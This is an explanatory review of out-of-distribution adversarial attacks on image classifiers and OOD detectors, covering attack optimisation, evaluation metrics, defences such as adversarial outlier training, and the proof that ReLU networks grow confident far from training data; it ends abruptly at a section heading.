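# Out-of-distribution adversarial attacks on neural networks, and whether compression or architecture changes their effect

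## What these attacks are, and the terms needed to discuss them

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. In an out-of-distribution adversarial attack, someone slightly alters a picture that belongs to none of the classes until the network assigns it to one with high confidence.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Handwritten digits and squares of random noise fit none of them. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) fed both to a network trained on CIFAR-10, taking each class in turn as the target and sampling 1,000 pictures for it. With unaltered digits, the average probability that the network gave the target ranged from 0.00 to 0.62,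 depending on the class. When they altered the digits within a per-pixel limit, the average rose to at least 0.99 for every target. Altered noise also reached at least 0.99 for every target. Unaltered noise already received a probability of 0.97 for one class and almost zero for another, so altering it mainly lets the attacker choose the class.

### From pixels to confidence

For the network, a picture is a list of numbers: 3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. Call the list x. With K classes, the network computes K raw scores from x, one per class, and these are the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

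pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the output cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of the classes. The closest possible output gives every class the same probability, which with ten classes means a confidence of 10%.

The exponential makes confidence touchy. Suppose nine of ten logits are equal and the tenth is higher by 3: the confidence is 69%. Widen the lead to 5 and it is 94%, and at 7 it passes 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, put much of the blame for overconfident answers on this. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. (The logits themselves also grow without limit far from the training data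 in the most common kind of network, which is a separate problem with its own proof.)

### Detectors, and how to score them

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the network's training data. It is out-of-distribution, or OOD, if it comes from another source and belongs to none of the network's classes, in which case the network should refuse to classify it. *Recti-Q* (2026), a paper on vision for small robots, uses "OOD robustness" differently, to mean accuracy on corrupted or restyled pictures of classes the network does have, such as a dog in fog, which the network should still label. It found that storing weights with four bits preserved accuracy on standard tests but lowered it on shifted ones. This result matters for anyone deploying such a robot, but it does not concern OOD inputs as defined here.

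OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) follows a common benchmark in separating near-OOD data, which show different things but look similar to the training data, from far-OOD data, which also look different. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs from the related CIFAR-100 dataset are near-OOD and handwritten digits from MNIST are far-OOD. Far-OOD inputs are typically easier to detect.

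An OOD detector is meant to catch these inputs. It computes a score S(x) for each input, accepts the input if S(x) is at least some threshold τ, and otherwise rejects it as OOD. Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means rejection. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Their digit classifier gave noise 91% confidence, but the baseline works better than that figure suggests. A detector only needs valid inputs to score higher than OOD ones, and real digits usually scored higher than the noise did.

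AUROC measures this ranking as the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for digits against noise. An AUROC below 50% means that OOD inputs mostly outrank in-distribution ones, which is what a successful attacker achieves.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but anyone running a detector has to pick one. FPR95 uses the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. A detector can look good on AUROC and poor on FPR95. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested the confidence score on a CIFAR-10 network with no attacker present, and reports an AUROC of about 92%, averaged over six OOD collections, and an FPR95 of about 52%. The score correctly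 ranked about nine in ten pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input, yet at the FPR95 threshold the detector accepted about half of the OOD images. Sehwag and colleagues call FPR95 the "false negative rate" because they treat OOD as the class to be detected.

### The attack as an optimization

The attacker holds an OOD input x and looks for a change δ that lifts the score as far as possible:

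maximize S(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Every pixel of the perturbed image x + δ must stay in its allowed range. The attack succeeds if the score reaches τ, and x + δ is then an OOD adversarial example.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most papers measure δ by the size of its largest entry, the l-infinity norm, so ε caps the change to each pixel value separately. The alternative is the l2 norm, the ordinary length of δ, which allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Some papers give ε for pixel values from 0 to 255 and others for values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255 on the second, about 3% of the range. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by that amount gives an l2 norm of about 1.7 on the 0 to 1 scale.

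Random noise has no content for an attacker to preserve, but Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons for still limiting changes to the starting input to a fixed budget. First, the starting picture often does matter, for instance when an attacker wants a harmless image to trip a content filter and still look harmless. Second, where it doesn't matter, the budget measures how near the wrongly accepted inputs are to an arbitrary point.

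The usual way to search for δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ S(x + δₜ)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, and δ₀ is zero or a random point within the budget. The gradient ∇ₓ S gives, for each pixel value, how fast the score would rise if that value rose. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the picture changes. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the step size α, unless its gradient is exactly zero. The projection Π brings the result back within the limits. For l-infinity, this means clipping each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and each pixel to its legal range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value starting from zero change can reach its limit in four steps, and further steps can change which pixel values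 are raised and which are lowered.

Attacks differ in what they optimize and how many steps they take. Sehwag and colleagues target a chosen class and run 100 to 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues take ten steps to reduce the entropy of the output, which concentrates the probability on one class without specifying which.

PGD's reputation comes largely from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it against ordinary classification, with the classifier's error in place of S. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test pictures. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same error, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence, but it comes from in-distribution pictures, and they acknowledge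 that isolated points with much higher error could exist where gradient steps don't reach.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a network is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial input within the budget. One well-known cause is gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker (for example, zero or random) although adversarial inputs still exist. Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence and, if necessary, with a substitute for the broken gradient.

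A certificate is a proved limit on the network's output for every input within the budget around a given point. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, show a photograph of a chimpanzee for which their CIFAR-10 network's confidence provably stays below 22.7% as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC is the AUROC computed using the certified worst-case score for every OOD input in a test. No attack within the budget can push the actual AUROC below it.

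### The reverse attack, and the familiar one

The same method can make a detector accept an OOD input or reject an in-distribution (ID) one. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) illustrates both attacks on a system built for CIFAR-10. In an OOD-to-ID attack, the detector accepts an altered image of a handwritten four, and the system gives it one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. In an ID-to-OOD attack, the detector rejects an altered image of a horse, which is a valid input. The attacker minimizes S in this second attack, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus. In Chen and colleagues' driving examples, a car mistakes an altered mailbox for a stop sign, or rejects an altered stop sign as unfamiliar and fails to act on it.

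Both of these differ from the best-known kind of adversarial example, in which an attacker alters a valid picture of one class, such as a cat, so that the network assigns it to another, such as a dog. That attack targets the classifier and doesn't require a detector. Chen and colleagues tested whether such pictures count as OOD. At a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the detectors they tried rejected between 4% and 13% of them, at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean photographs. They conclude that the pictures remain in-distribution. That seems right for such a small budget, but the test is somewhat circular because most of those detectors rely on the network's confidence, which stays high when an attack makes the network confidently wrong.

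A detector should still treat an OOD input as OOD after a slight alteration. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, argue that such an input differs so much in meaning from the network's classes that an imperceptible change should never move it into one of them. For example, a digit is still the same digit, not a truck, after every pixel shifts by a hundredth.

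Neither group defends accepting the digit, but they disagree about whether a detector should reject a perturbed valid input. Chen and colleagues allow only changes that preserve what the picture shows, so a perturbed stop sign is still a stop sign and rejecting it is an error. Meinke and colleagues accept this for changes that resemble camera noise, but they point out that other changes are so unlike anything a camera produces that a detector should arguably reject the result. They also have a practical reason for leaving perturbed valid inputs out of their method, since robustness on the in-distribution side tends to reduce accuracy on clean pictures. The disagreement is about what a detector is for. Chen and colleagues are right if it is meant to protect correct labels, but a detector meant to flag whatever departs from the training data can fairly flag a carefully computed pattern of pixel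 changes.

### Pruning and quantization

Networks in practical use have often been compressed to make them smaller and reduce the computation they need. Pruning does this by removing parts of the network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, often the smallest ones, wherever they are in the network. It typically preserves accuracy, but *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that it needs extreme sparsity and specialized data structures before the network runs faster. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, filters (the small pattern-matchers in a convolutional layer) or the channels they produce. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also includes attention heads and entire layers. The result is an ordinary, smaller network that needs no special hardware or software, though the loss of accuracy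 can be larger at high pruning rates.

Quantization keeps all the weights and stores each with fewer bits, and often does the same for the activations, the values that pass between layers. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) gives the usual rule for a weight w:

Q(w) = s · clamp(⌊(w − z)/s⌋) + z

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring levels, z is an offset, the brackets round down to a whole number and the clamp keeps that number within the available range. Four bits allow 16 levels. If the weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, then s is 0.1, and with z at −0.8 a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Post-training quantization applies the rule to a finished network without further training. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training loop. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) explains that the network can then settle at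 a point that suits the rounded weights. Because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, its gradient is zero, so training treats the gradient as 1 inside the range (the "straight-through estimator"). Attackers use the same method when a defence rounds the pixels or the activations, because the flat steps would otherwise mask the gradient.

### The question a 2021 survey left open

Compression can remove much of a network with little loss of test accuracy, the usual measure of its effect. *Dynamic Neural Network Architectural and Topological Adaptation and Related Methods* (Kummer, 2021), a survey of 24 works on making networks more efficient, lists a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with 80% of its weights pruned. This version scored 76.73% on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes of photographs, compared with 77.01% for the original. All 24 works report test accuracy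 or test error, but none guarantees a limit on how much accuracy a network can lose when it is modified.

Test accuracy, though, is measured only on in-distribution inputs. It would not reveal that two networks give the same predictions for every photograph in the CIFAR-10 test set but different ones for a digit or a patch of noise. Removing weights might weaken an attack by eliminating some of the paths through which a small change to the input reaches the logits, or strengthen it by eliminating whatever kept confidence low on unfamiliar images.

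Kummer listed how architectural adaptation and quantization affect a network's robustness to OOD attacks as an open question in the field. Architectural adaptation includes pruning, as well as growing layers that are too small, scaling a network's width up or down before training, and skipping channels while the network runs. For provable detection of such attacks, Kummer could point to the work of Bitterwolf and colleagues, who had certified networks that had not been pruned or quantized.

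## The 2019 Princeton experiments and later attempts to train against the attack

Sehwag and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, attacked 11 convolutional networks: three for handwritten digits (MNIST), six for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. Their study produced the altered digits and noise that a CIFAR-10 network assigned to whatever class the attacker chose. Some of the networks had no defence, and others used leading methods for resisting attacks or detecting OOD inputs. Researchers had mostly tested the first kind of defence on attacks that start from valid pictures, and the second on unaltered OOD pictures.

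For each network, the group took OOD pictures from the other datasets. They added photographs from VOC12 (a collection for testing object recognition), 10,000 photographs from a website that serves random images, and 10,000 square images of Gaussian noise. They made sure the photographs' classes did not overlap with the network's own.

Every attack had a target class, usually picked at random from those the network did not already predict. The target success rate is the share of altered pictures that the network assigned to that class. Requiring a specific class is a stricter test of the attacker than OOD detection requires, since an attacker can fool a detector with any class. The budget was 8/255 for most CIFAR-10 tests, 16/255 for ImageNet, and 0.1 or 0.3 of the pixel range for digits.

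### Defended classifiers

The undefended CIFAR-10 network gave the attacker the chosen class 100% of the time, from valid and OOD photographs alike. Two defended networks did better. One had gone through adversarial training, in which PGD alters each training picture and the weights then change to classify the altered picture correctly. The other came from a provable method by Wong and Kolter, which computes an outer limit on everything the network could output within the budget and trains against the worst case inside that limit. These are their target success rates at 8/255:

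| Starting pictures | Adversarially trained | Provably trained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (valid) | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 23.4% |
| Web photographs | 46.3% | 19.8% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 26.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 29.1% |

Against the adversarially trained network, the attacker succeeded roughly twice as often when starting from OOD photographs and nearly four times as often when starting from noise. The network's average confidence was 0.86 on the altered noise, up from 0.52 on unaltered noise. Digits were the exception, which Sehwag and colleagues tentatively attributed to the digits' peculiar structure.

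Some gap between valid and OOD pictures is unsurprising, because an attack on a photograph of a horse must overcome a lot of evidence for "horse", and noise contains no such evidence. But the 87.9% success rate from noise is also high in absolute terms, and it probably understates the network's vulnerability. Success from noise fell to 7.1% when the attacker had to reach the class that the network considered least likely. If the random targets were spread evenly over the nine available classes, success on the other eight must have been about 98%, and an attacker who only wants the noise accepted would avoid the one difficult class.

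The provably trained network is weaker evidence than its row in the table suggests. Sehwag and colleagues trained it to withstand a budget of 2/255 but attacked it at 8/255, because training at 8/255 left it with only 27.1% accuracy on clean photographs. The attack also moved noise from one class to another while barely changing the network's average confidence, which was 0.31 before the attack and 0.32 after it, compared with 0.57 for valid photographs. Many of these successes would therefore not count as OOD adversarial examples in the sense used here.

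The digit network trained with Wong and Kolter's method gives a cleaner test because training and attack both used a budget of 0.1. The attacker reached the target class from 0.6% of valid digits, but from 72.1% of ImageNet photographs and 79.0% of noise squares, with an average confidence of at least 0.97.

### Why the robustness does not carry over

None of this contradicts the defences' own guarantees or aims. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimize

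E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log pᵧ(x + δ) ]

where the average E runs over training pictures x with their correct labels y. The loss goes up if the network's answer changes within ε of a photograph of a frog. Whatever the network does around a patch of noise never enters the loss. Wong and Kolter's certificate has the same scope: it limits the error around pictures from the training distribution, and remains perfectly true while the network misbehaves everywhere else.

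Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a two-dimensional toy problem with two valid classes in the middle of a square and two regions of outliers in opposite corners. The classes and outliers are far enough apart that a network could, even under attack, classify every valid point correctly and detect every outlier. The researchers trained a small network on this problem in four ways and concluded that training must include attacked outliers as well as attacked valid points.

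Still, some robustness does carry over to OOD images. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) measured the AUROC of CIFAR-10 networks when an attacker alters every OOD image, within an l2 budget of 1.0, to raise the network's confidence. An ordinary network scored 1.6%. Their best adversarially trained network scored 57.4%, a large improvement but only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

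### Detectors

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 systems built to detect OOD inputs. The first, ODIN, divides the logits by a large number (1,000 here) before the softmax, which makes the confidence less extreme. It also shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, which tends to rise more for valid inputs than for OOD ones. The second system uses confidence-calibrated training, which changes the classifier. Another network generates images near the edge of the training data, and the classifier learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes for those images.

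ODIN and the confidence-calibrated network both used the FPR95 threshold. ODIN detected more than 78% of the unaltered pictures from each OOD source. When the pictures were altered with a budget of 8/255, it accepted 81.6% of the web photographs as in-distribution, and at 16/255 it accepted at least 97% of the pictures from every source except noise. The confidence-calibrated network's highest acceptance rate at 8/255 was 47.1%, for altered pictures from VOC12.

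The second figure, 47.1%, is best read as a lower limit on the damage. Doubling the attacker's budget hardly changed it, and even removing the budget limit did not bring it close to 100%. With no limit, the attacker could replace the OOD picture with a valid photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the search was failing to find inputs that certainly exist. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that gradient masking caused this failure.

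ODIN's results on altered noise differed sharply between two architectures. On a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, ODIN let through none of the noise at 8/255 and only 4.2% at 16/255. On a wide residual network, it let through nearly all of it. Both networks classify about 95% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, so their accuracy did not predict the difference. This is a single comparison on one kind of input, and the same DenseNet did poorly on photographs and digits.

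The Princeton researchers also tested MagNet, a defence that passes each picture through an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) and rejects pictures that come out too different. It failed on CIFAR-10, where 97.3% of altered web photographs were classified as the attacker's chosen class. On digits it worked well against OOD pictures. At most 1.2% of altered photographs got past it, compared with 32.3% of altered digits. An autoencoder trained on digits reproduces photographs so badly that the difference was around ten times the rejection threshold, and the attacker could not reduce it enough within the limit on changes to each picture. Shifting the photographs' pixels toward black beforehand, so that they resembled the background of a digit, raised the attack's success rate to as much as 12%.

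The attack also worked on a commercial system whose internals the group could not see. The image-recognition company Clarifai offered a content filter that sorts pictures into "safe" and four objectionable classes. Sehwag and colleagues started with ten MNIST digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten squares of noise, all of which the filter rated safe. They estimated gradients from its answers and altered the pictures until it had put all 30 into each of the four other classes. This took 3,000 queries on average, and the filter's mean confidence was 0.7. Someone could use such pictures to swamp a website's human moderators with harmless material.

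### An extra class for everything else

Their proposed remedy adds a "background" class to the network. Training then combines two adversarial losses: one for valid pictures with their usual labels, and one for OOD pictures with the background label. PGD alters both kinds of picture. They used 5,000 pictures from each OOD source, as many as CIFAR-10 has per class, and measured how often an attacker could still reach a random CIFAR-10 class at 8/255. The columns show where the attacker's pictures came from:

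| OOD pictures in training | ImageNet | VOC12 | Web photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
| MNIST | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Web photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| All four | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

(The figure for noise with no extra pictures is 88.6% in these results and 87.9% in the paper's main ones.)

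How well the remedy works against unseen sources depends heavily on the training pictures. Training on ImageNet's varied pictures gave complete protection against noise and modest protection against VOC12 and the web photographs. Training on digits helped very little. Training on the web photographs almost eliminated attacks from the same website but left VOC12 attacks at 54.5%. The network may have learned to recognize that website's pictures rather than anything general about unfamiliar photographs.

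Clean accuracy fell only slightly, by at most 1 percentage point with one extra source and 3.1 with all four. But the protection weakened quickly for perturbations larger than 8/255. At 16/255, attacks on the network trained on all four sources still reached their target from 49.0% of ImageNet pictures and 80.2% of VOC12 pictures. Sehwag and colleagues call this training a first step and name robustness against all OOD inputs as the main unsolved problem.

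### Training on worst-case outliers

Later methods also attacked outliers during training, but used far more of them. They build on outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. It trains the network to give every class the same probability on a large, varied collection of unrelated pictures. It works very well without an attacker. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 98.5%, which fell to 25.1% when they attacked both the valid and the OOD pictures with a budget of just 1/255.

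Their own method, ALOE (Adversarial Learning with inliner and Outlier Exposure), replaces each outlier with the worst version of it that PGD can find. RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, does the same with different budgets. Both minimize a loss of this form:

E_in [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_in of −log pᵧ(x + δ) ] + λ · E_out [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_out of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(z + δ) ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on valid pictures x. In the second, z is an outlier and K is the number of classes. The expression after the minus sign is the average log-probability across all classes, so the term is smallest when every class has the same probability. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a loss of 2.30, while 99% on one class with the remainder shared evenly gives 6.12. At each training step, PGD searches for the change δ that raises this loss most, and training then adjusts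 the weights to reduce it. λ sets how much the outliers count.

ALOE uses an l-infinity budget of 1/255 for both valid pictures and outliers, and a λ of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, under the attack that reduced outlier exposure to 25.1%, its AUROC was 91.3%. Chen and colleagues also trained two partial versions. Attacking only the valid pictures and using no outliers gave 66.7%, and adding unaltered outliers gave 78.4%. So more than half of the gain over plain adversarial training came from attacking the outliers. But at the FPR95 threshold, ALOE still accepted 54% of OOD pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its AUROC was 61.2%.

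RATIO limits the l2 length of changes to 1.0 around outliers and to 0.25 or 0.5 around valid pictures. Augustin and colleagues attacked the OOD pictures with 100 steps of a self-tuning form of PGD and five random restarts. Under this attack, the CIFAR-10 network trained with the 0.25 limit had an AUROC of 84.3%. It classified 93.5% of clean test photographs correctly, compared with 96.2% for an ordinary network. The AUROC under attack was 97.5% for a network trained on photographed house numbers and 54.5% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

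Training on attacked outliers unexpectedly made networks more robust to attacks on valid pictures too. RATIO classified 70.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly at an l2 budget of 0.5, compared with 65.0% for adversarial training alone at the same training budget. A network trained with attacks on outliers but not on valid pictures got 52.3% right, while an ordinary network got none right. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to spurious features, patterns that affect the output but aren't part of what the picture shows. A network that learns to ignore them in outliers seems to ignore them in valid pictures too. RATIO also uses more pictures in training, which they think reduces overfitting.

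*ATOM* (2020), by the same five researchers as ALOE, is closer to the background-class approach. Most outliers in a large collection are too easy to teach the network much, so before each round of training ATOM selects outliers near the current boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, a step called outlier mining. According to *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of such methods, PGD then alters half of the selected outliers, and the network learns to put them in an additional class, number K + 1. This is meant to keep the boundary far enough from the outliers that a small change cannot carry one across it. ATOM does not defend against attacks that make the detector reject valid pictures.

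### What stronger attacks did to these defences

Meinke and colleagues re-examined two published defences, ATOM and the earlier ACET, which trains for low confidence around attacked outliers. They used networks released by the ATOM researchers, which had been trained against changes of 8/255. The ATOM paper had reported a nearly perfect AUROC under attack. Meinke and colleagues altered only the OOD pictures and limited the changes to 0.01, about a third of the size used in training. On four OOD sources, ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to between 8.6% and 40.0%. On CIFAR-100, ATOM's AUROC was at most 15.0% and ACET's was at most 2.1%.

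They explain that these methods train the network to have a flat output around outliers, which can mask the gradient. So they ran several attacks and kept the worst result for each picture. One was Square Attack, which tries 5,000 random changes and needs no gradients. Their version of PGD started from seven points, including a copy of the picture with its contrast reduced as far as the budget allowed, and halved its step size whenever a step did not raise the confidence.

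The released ACET network for CIFAR-10 withstood all of this, with an AUROC between 80.5% and 98.3%. But when Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with a different architecture and different outliers, the AUROC was below 5% for three of the four sources. Retraining improved ATOM on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC reached 50% to 81%, though accuracy on clean photographs dropped to 68%, from about 77% for an ordinary network. Augustin and colleagues found that ACET worked on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 but not with the deeper ResNet-50, where the attack seemed to stop working partway through training. Because these defences are so unstable, a good score for one trained network is weak evidence that the next will do well, especially if it has a different architecture.

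A broader test came from Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* They raised the budget to 8/255, retrained the main defences for it, and aimed PGD directly at each detector's score. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD test sets:

| Detector | No attack | Valid pictures attacked | OOD pictures attacked | Both attacked |
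|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, undefended | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD (their own) | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The main finding, that almost every earlier defence does worse than guessing, rests on the last column. That test is severe because it perturbs both inputs in each comparison, which effectively doubles the budget, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge. The fourth column is the relevant one for someone worried only about OOD inputs. There, ALOE does slightly better than guessing and ATOM slightly worse. Neither is much use, but "worse than random" overstates ALOE's failure to detect attacked OOD inputs.

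They also show that an earlier evaluation overstated the robustness of OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to the network. OSAD's developers had tested its detection with an attack on the classifier, which left the detector's AUROC at 81.3%. An attack on the detector itself, with the same budget and only the valid pictures altered, lowered it to 54.4%.

ATD, their replacement, uses a separate network called the discriminator to tell valid inputs from outliers, rather than using the classifier's confidence. The discriminator works on features from an adversarially trained classifier. It trains on attacked valid pictures, attacked real outliers, and artificial outliers from a generator trained to fool it. Using features from an ordinarily trained classifier instead lowered the AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9% when both valid inputs and outliers were attacked.

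ATD's scores may also fall under a stronger attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with 100 PGD steps from one random start, which is much less than Meinke and colleagues used. The two groups' results for ATOM on CIFAR-100 suggest that this matters. With only the OOD pictures under attack, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 72.8% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while Meinke and colleagues got the released network down to 15.0% or less with a limit a third as large. The OOD test sets differ and the trained networks may too, but a larger limit should lower the AUROC further. The most likely explanation is that plain PGD was getting stuck. Attacks transferred from other networks did not break ATD, which is some evidence against gradient masking, but this is a weaker check than Square Attack.

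### Newer defences and how to read their scores

Tests have since become more demanding. *RODEO* (2025), which trains a detector on outliers adapted to the task, tests it against PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random restarts, and against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Square Attack. AutoAttack was designed for ordinary classifiers, and part of it relies on a loss that needs at least three outputs. An outlier detector has fewer, so that part has to be left out, and a detector that survives "AutoAttack" has passed a less complete test than a classifier that does.

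Not all recent defences depend on adversarial training. Stoica and colleagues, for example, use smoothing, which works with many noisy copies of an input.

How a paper combines its results also matters. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes earlier work for relying on PGD alone, and reports averages over five attacks and a condition with no attack. Testing several attacks is useful, but a real attacker would use whichever works best, and including unaltered pictures raises the average. A detector with an AUROC of 95% on unaltered pictures and 45% under each of the five attacks would average 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, even though it scored below 50% under every attack.

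## The proof that ReLU networks grow confident far from their training data

All of these defences try to keep confidence low on OOD inputs by changing how the network learns. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a limit on what this can achieve for ReLU networks, the most common kind. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network almost certain of some class. However, the theorem concerns inputs far beyond the range of any image, so attacks on images need a separate explanation.

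### One affine function per region

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, t). It passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Everything else in the network multiplies by weights and adds constants. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is therefore a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row per class, and the vector a has one constant per class. If the input changes enough for a unit to switch, V and a change. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a. Convolutional layers, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling preserve this structure.

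A toy network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes makes this concrete:

h₁ = max(0, 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂)

f₁ = 1.2h₁ − 0.4h₂

f₂ = −1.0h₁ + 0.6h₂

At the point (1, 0), the hidden units are 0.9 and 0.3 and the logits are 0.96 and −0.72. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. Here the gap is 1.68, and the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−1.68)) = 0.843. The network has four regions:

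| Units switched on | Logit gap f₁ − f₂ |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.68x₁ − 1.68x₂ |
| Only h₁ | 1.98x₁ − 0.88x₂ |
| Only h₂ | −0.3x₁ − 0.8x₂ |
| Neither | 0 |

The point (5, 0) is in the same region as (1, 0), so its gap is five times as large, at 8.4. The confidence is now 0.9998, although the input has only become bigger.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input x, and for any confidence level below 1, there is a factor α and a class k such that the network assigns class k at least that probability on the input αx. As α grows, the probability tends to 1. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume.

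As α grows, αx moves outward from the origin along a straight ray. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region V and a are fixed. If vₖ is the row of V for class k, the gap between classes k and j is

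fₖ(αx) − fⱼ(αx) = α · ⟨vₖ − vⱼ, x⟩ + (aₖ − aⱼ)

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Take k to be the class whose row has the largest product with x. Since no two rows are identical, ties occur only on a set with no volume. Without a tie, the first term grows in proportion to α for every other class j, while the constants stay the same. The confidence is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes, so it tends to 1.

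The toy network also has directions in which confidence does not grow. Along the diagonal through (1, 1), which is one of the exceptions without volume, the two logits are equal, so the confidence stays at 0.5. At (−1, 0), both hidden units are off, so both rows of V are zero and the theorem's condition does not hold. The confidence is 0.5 there too, and it stays at 0.5 in nearly a quarter of all directions, however far out the input lies.

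Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, and find it hardly imaginable that normal training would violate it unless the output were constant anyway. That is plausible for a wide network, where the units in a layer are unlikely to all be off at once. The assumption is less safe for networks trained to have low confidence on outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked their own digit classifiers, the gradient was exactly zero at most OOD inputs, so the output was flat there. However, those flat areas lay within the range of real images, and the theorem needs the condition only in regions that extend to infinity.

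Rescaling the output does not avoid the problem. In the toy network, dividing the logits by 1,000, as ODIN does, lowers the confidence at (5, 0) to 0.502, but at (5000, 0) it is 0.9998 again. Pruning or rounding the weights does not avoid it either, because the network is still piecewise affine. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem.

They also proved that some classifiers don't have it. A radial basis function (RBF) network builds each logit from bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points:

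fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from every training point xₗ, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability close to 1/K. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) draws a similar contrast between piecewise-affine networks, whose outputs diverge, and bounded representations, which converge toward a constant. A constant output can still be overconfident, for example if the network settles at 99% for one class.

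### Real images have limits

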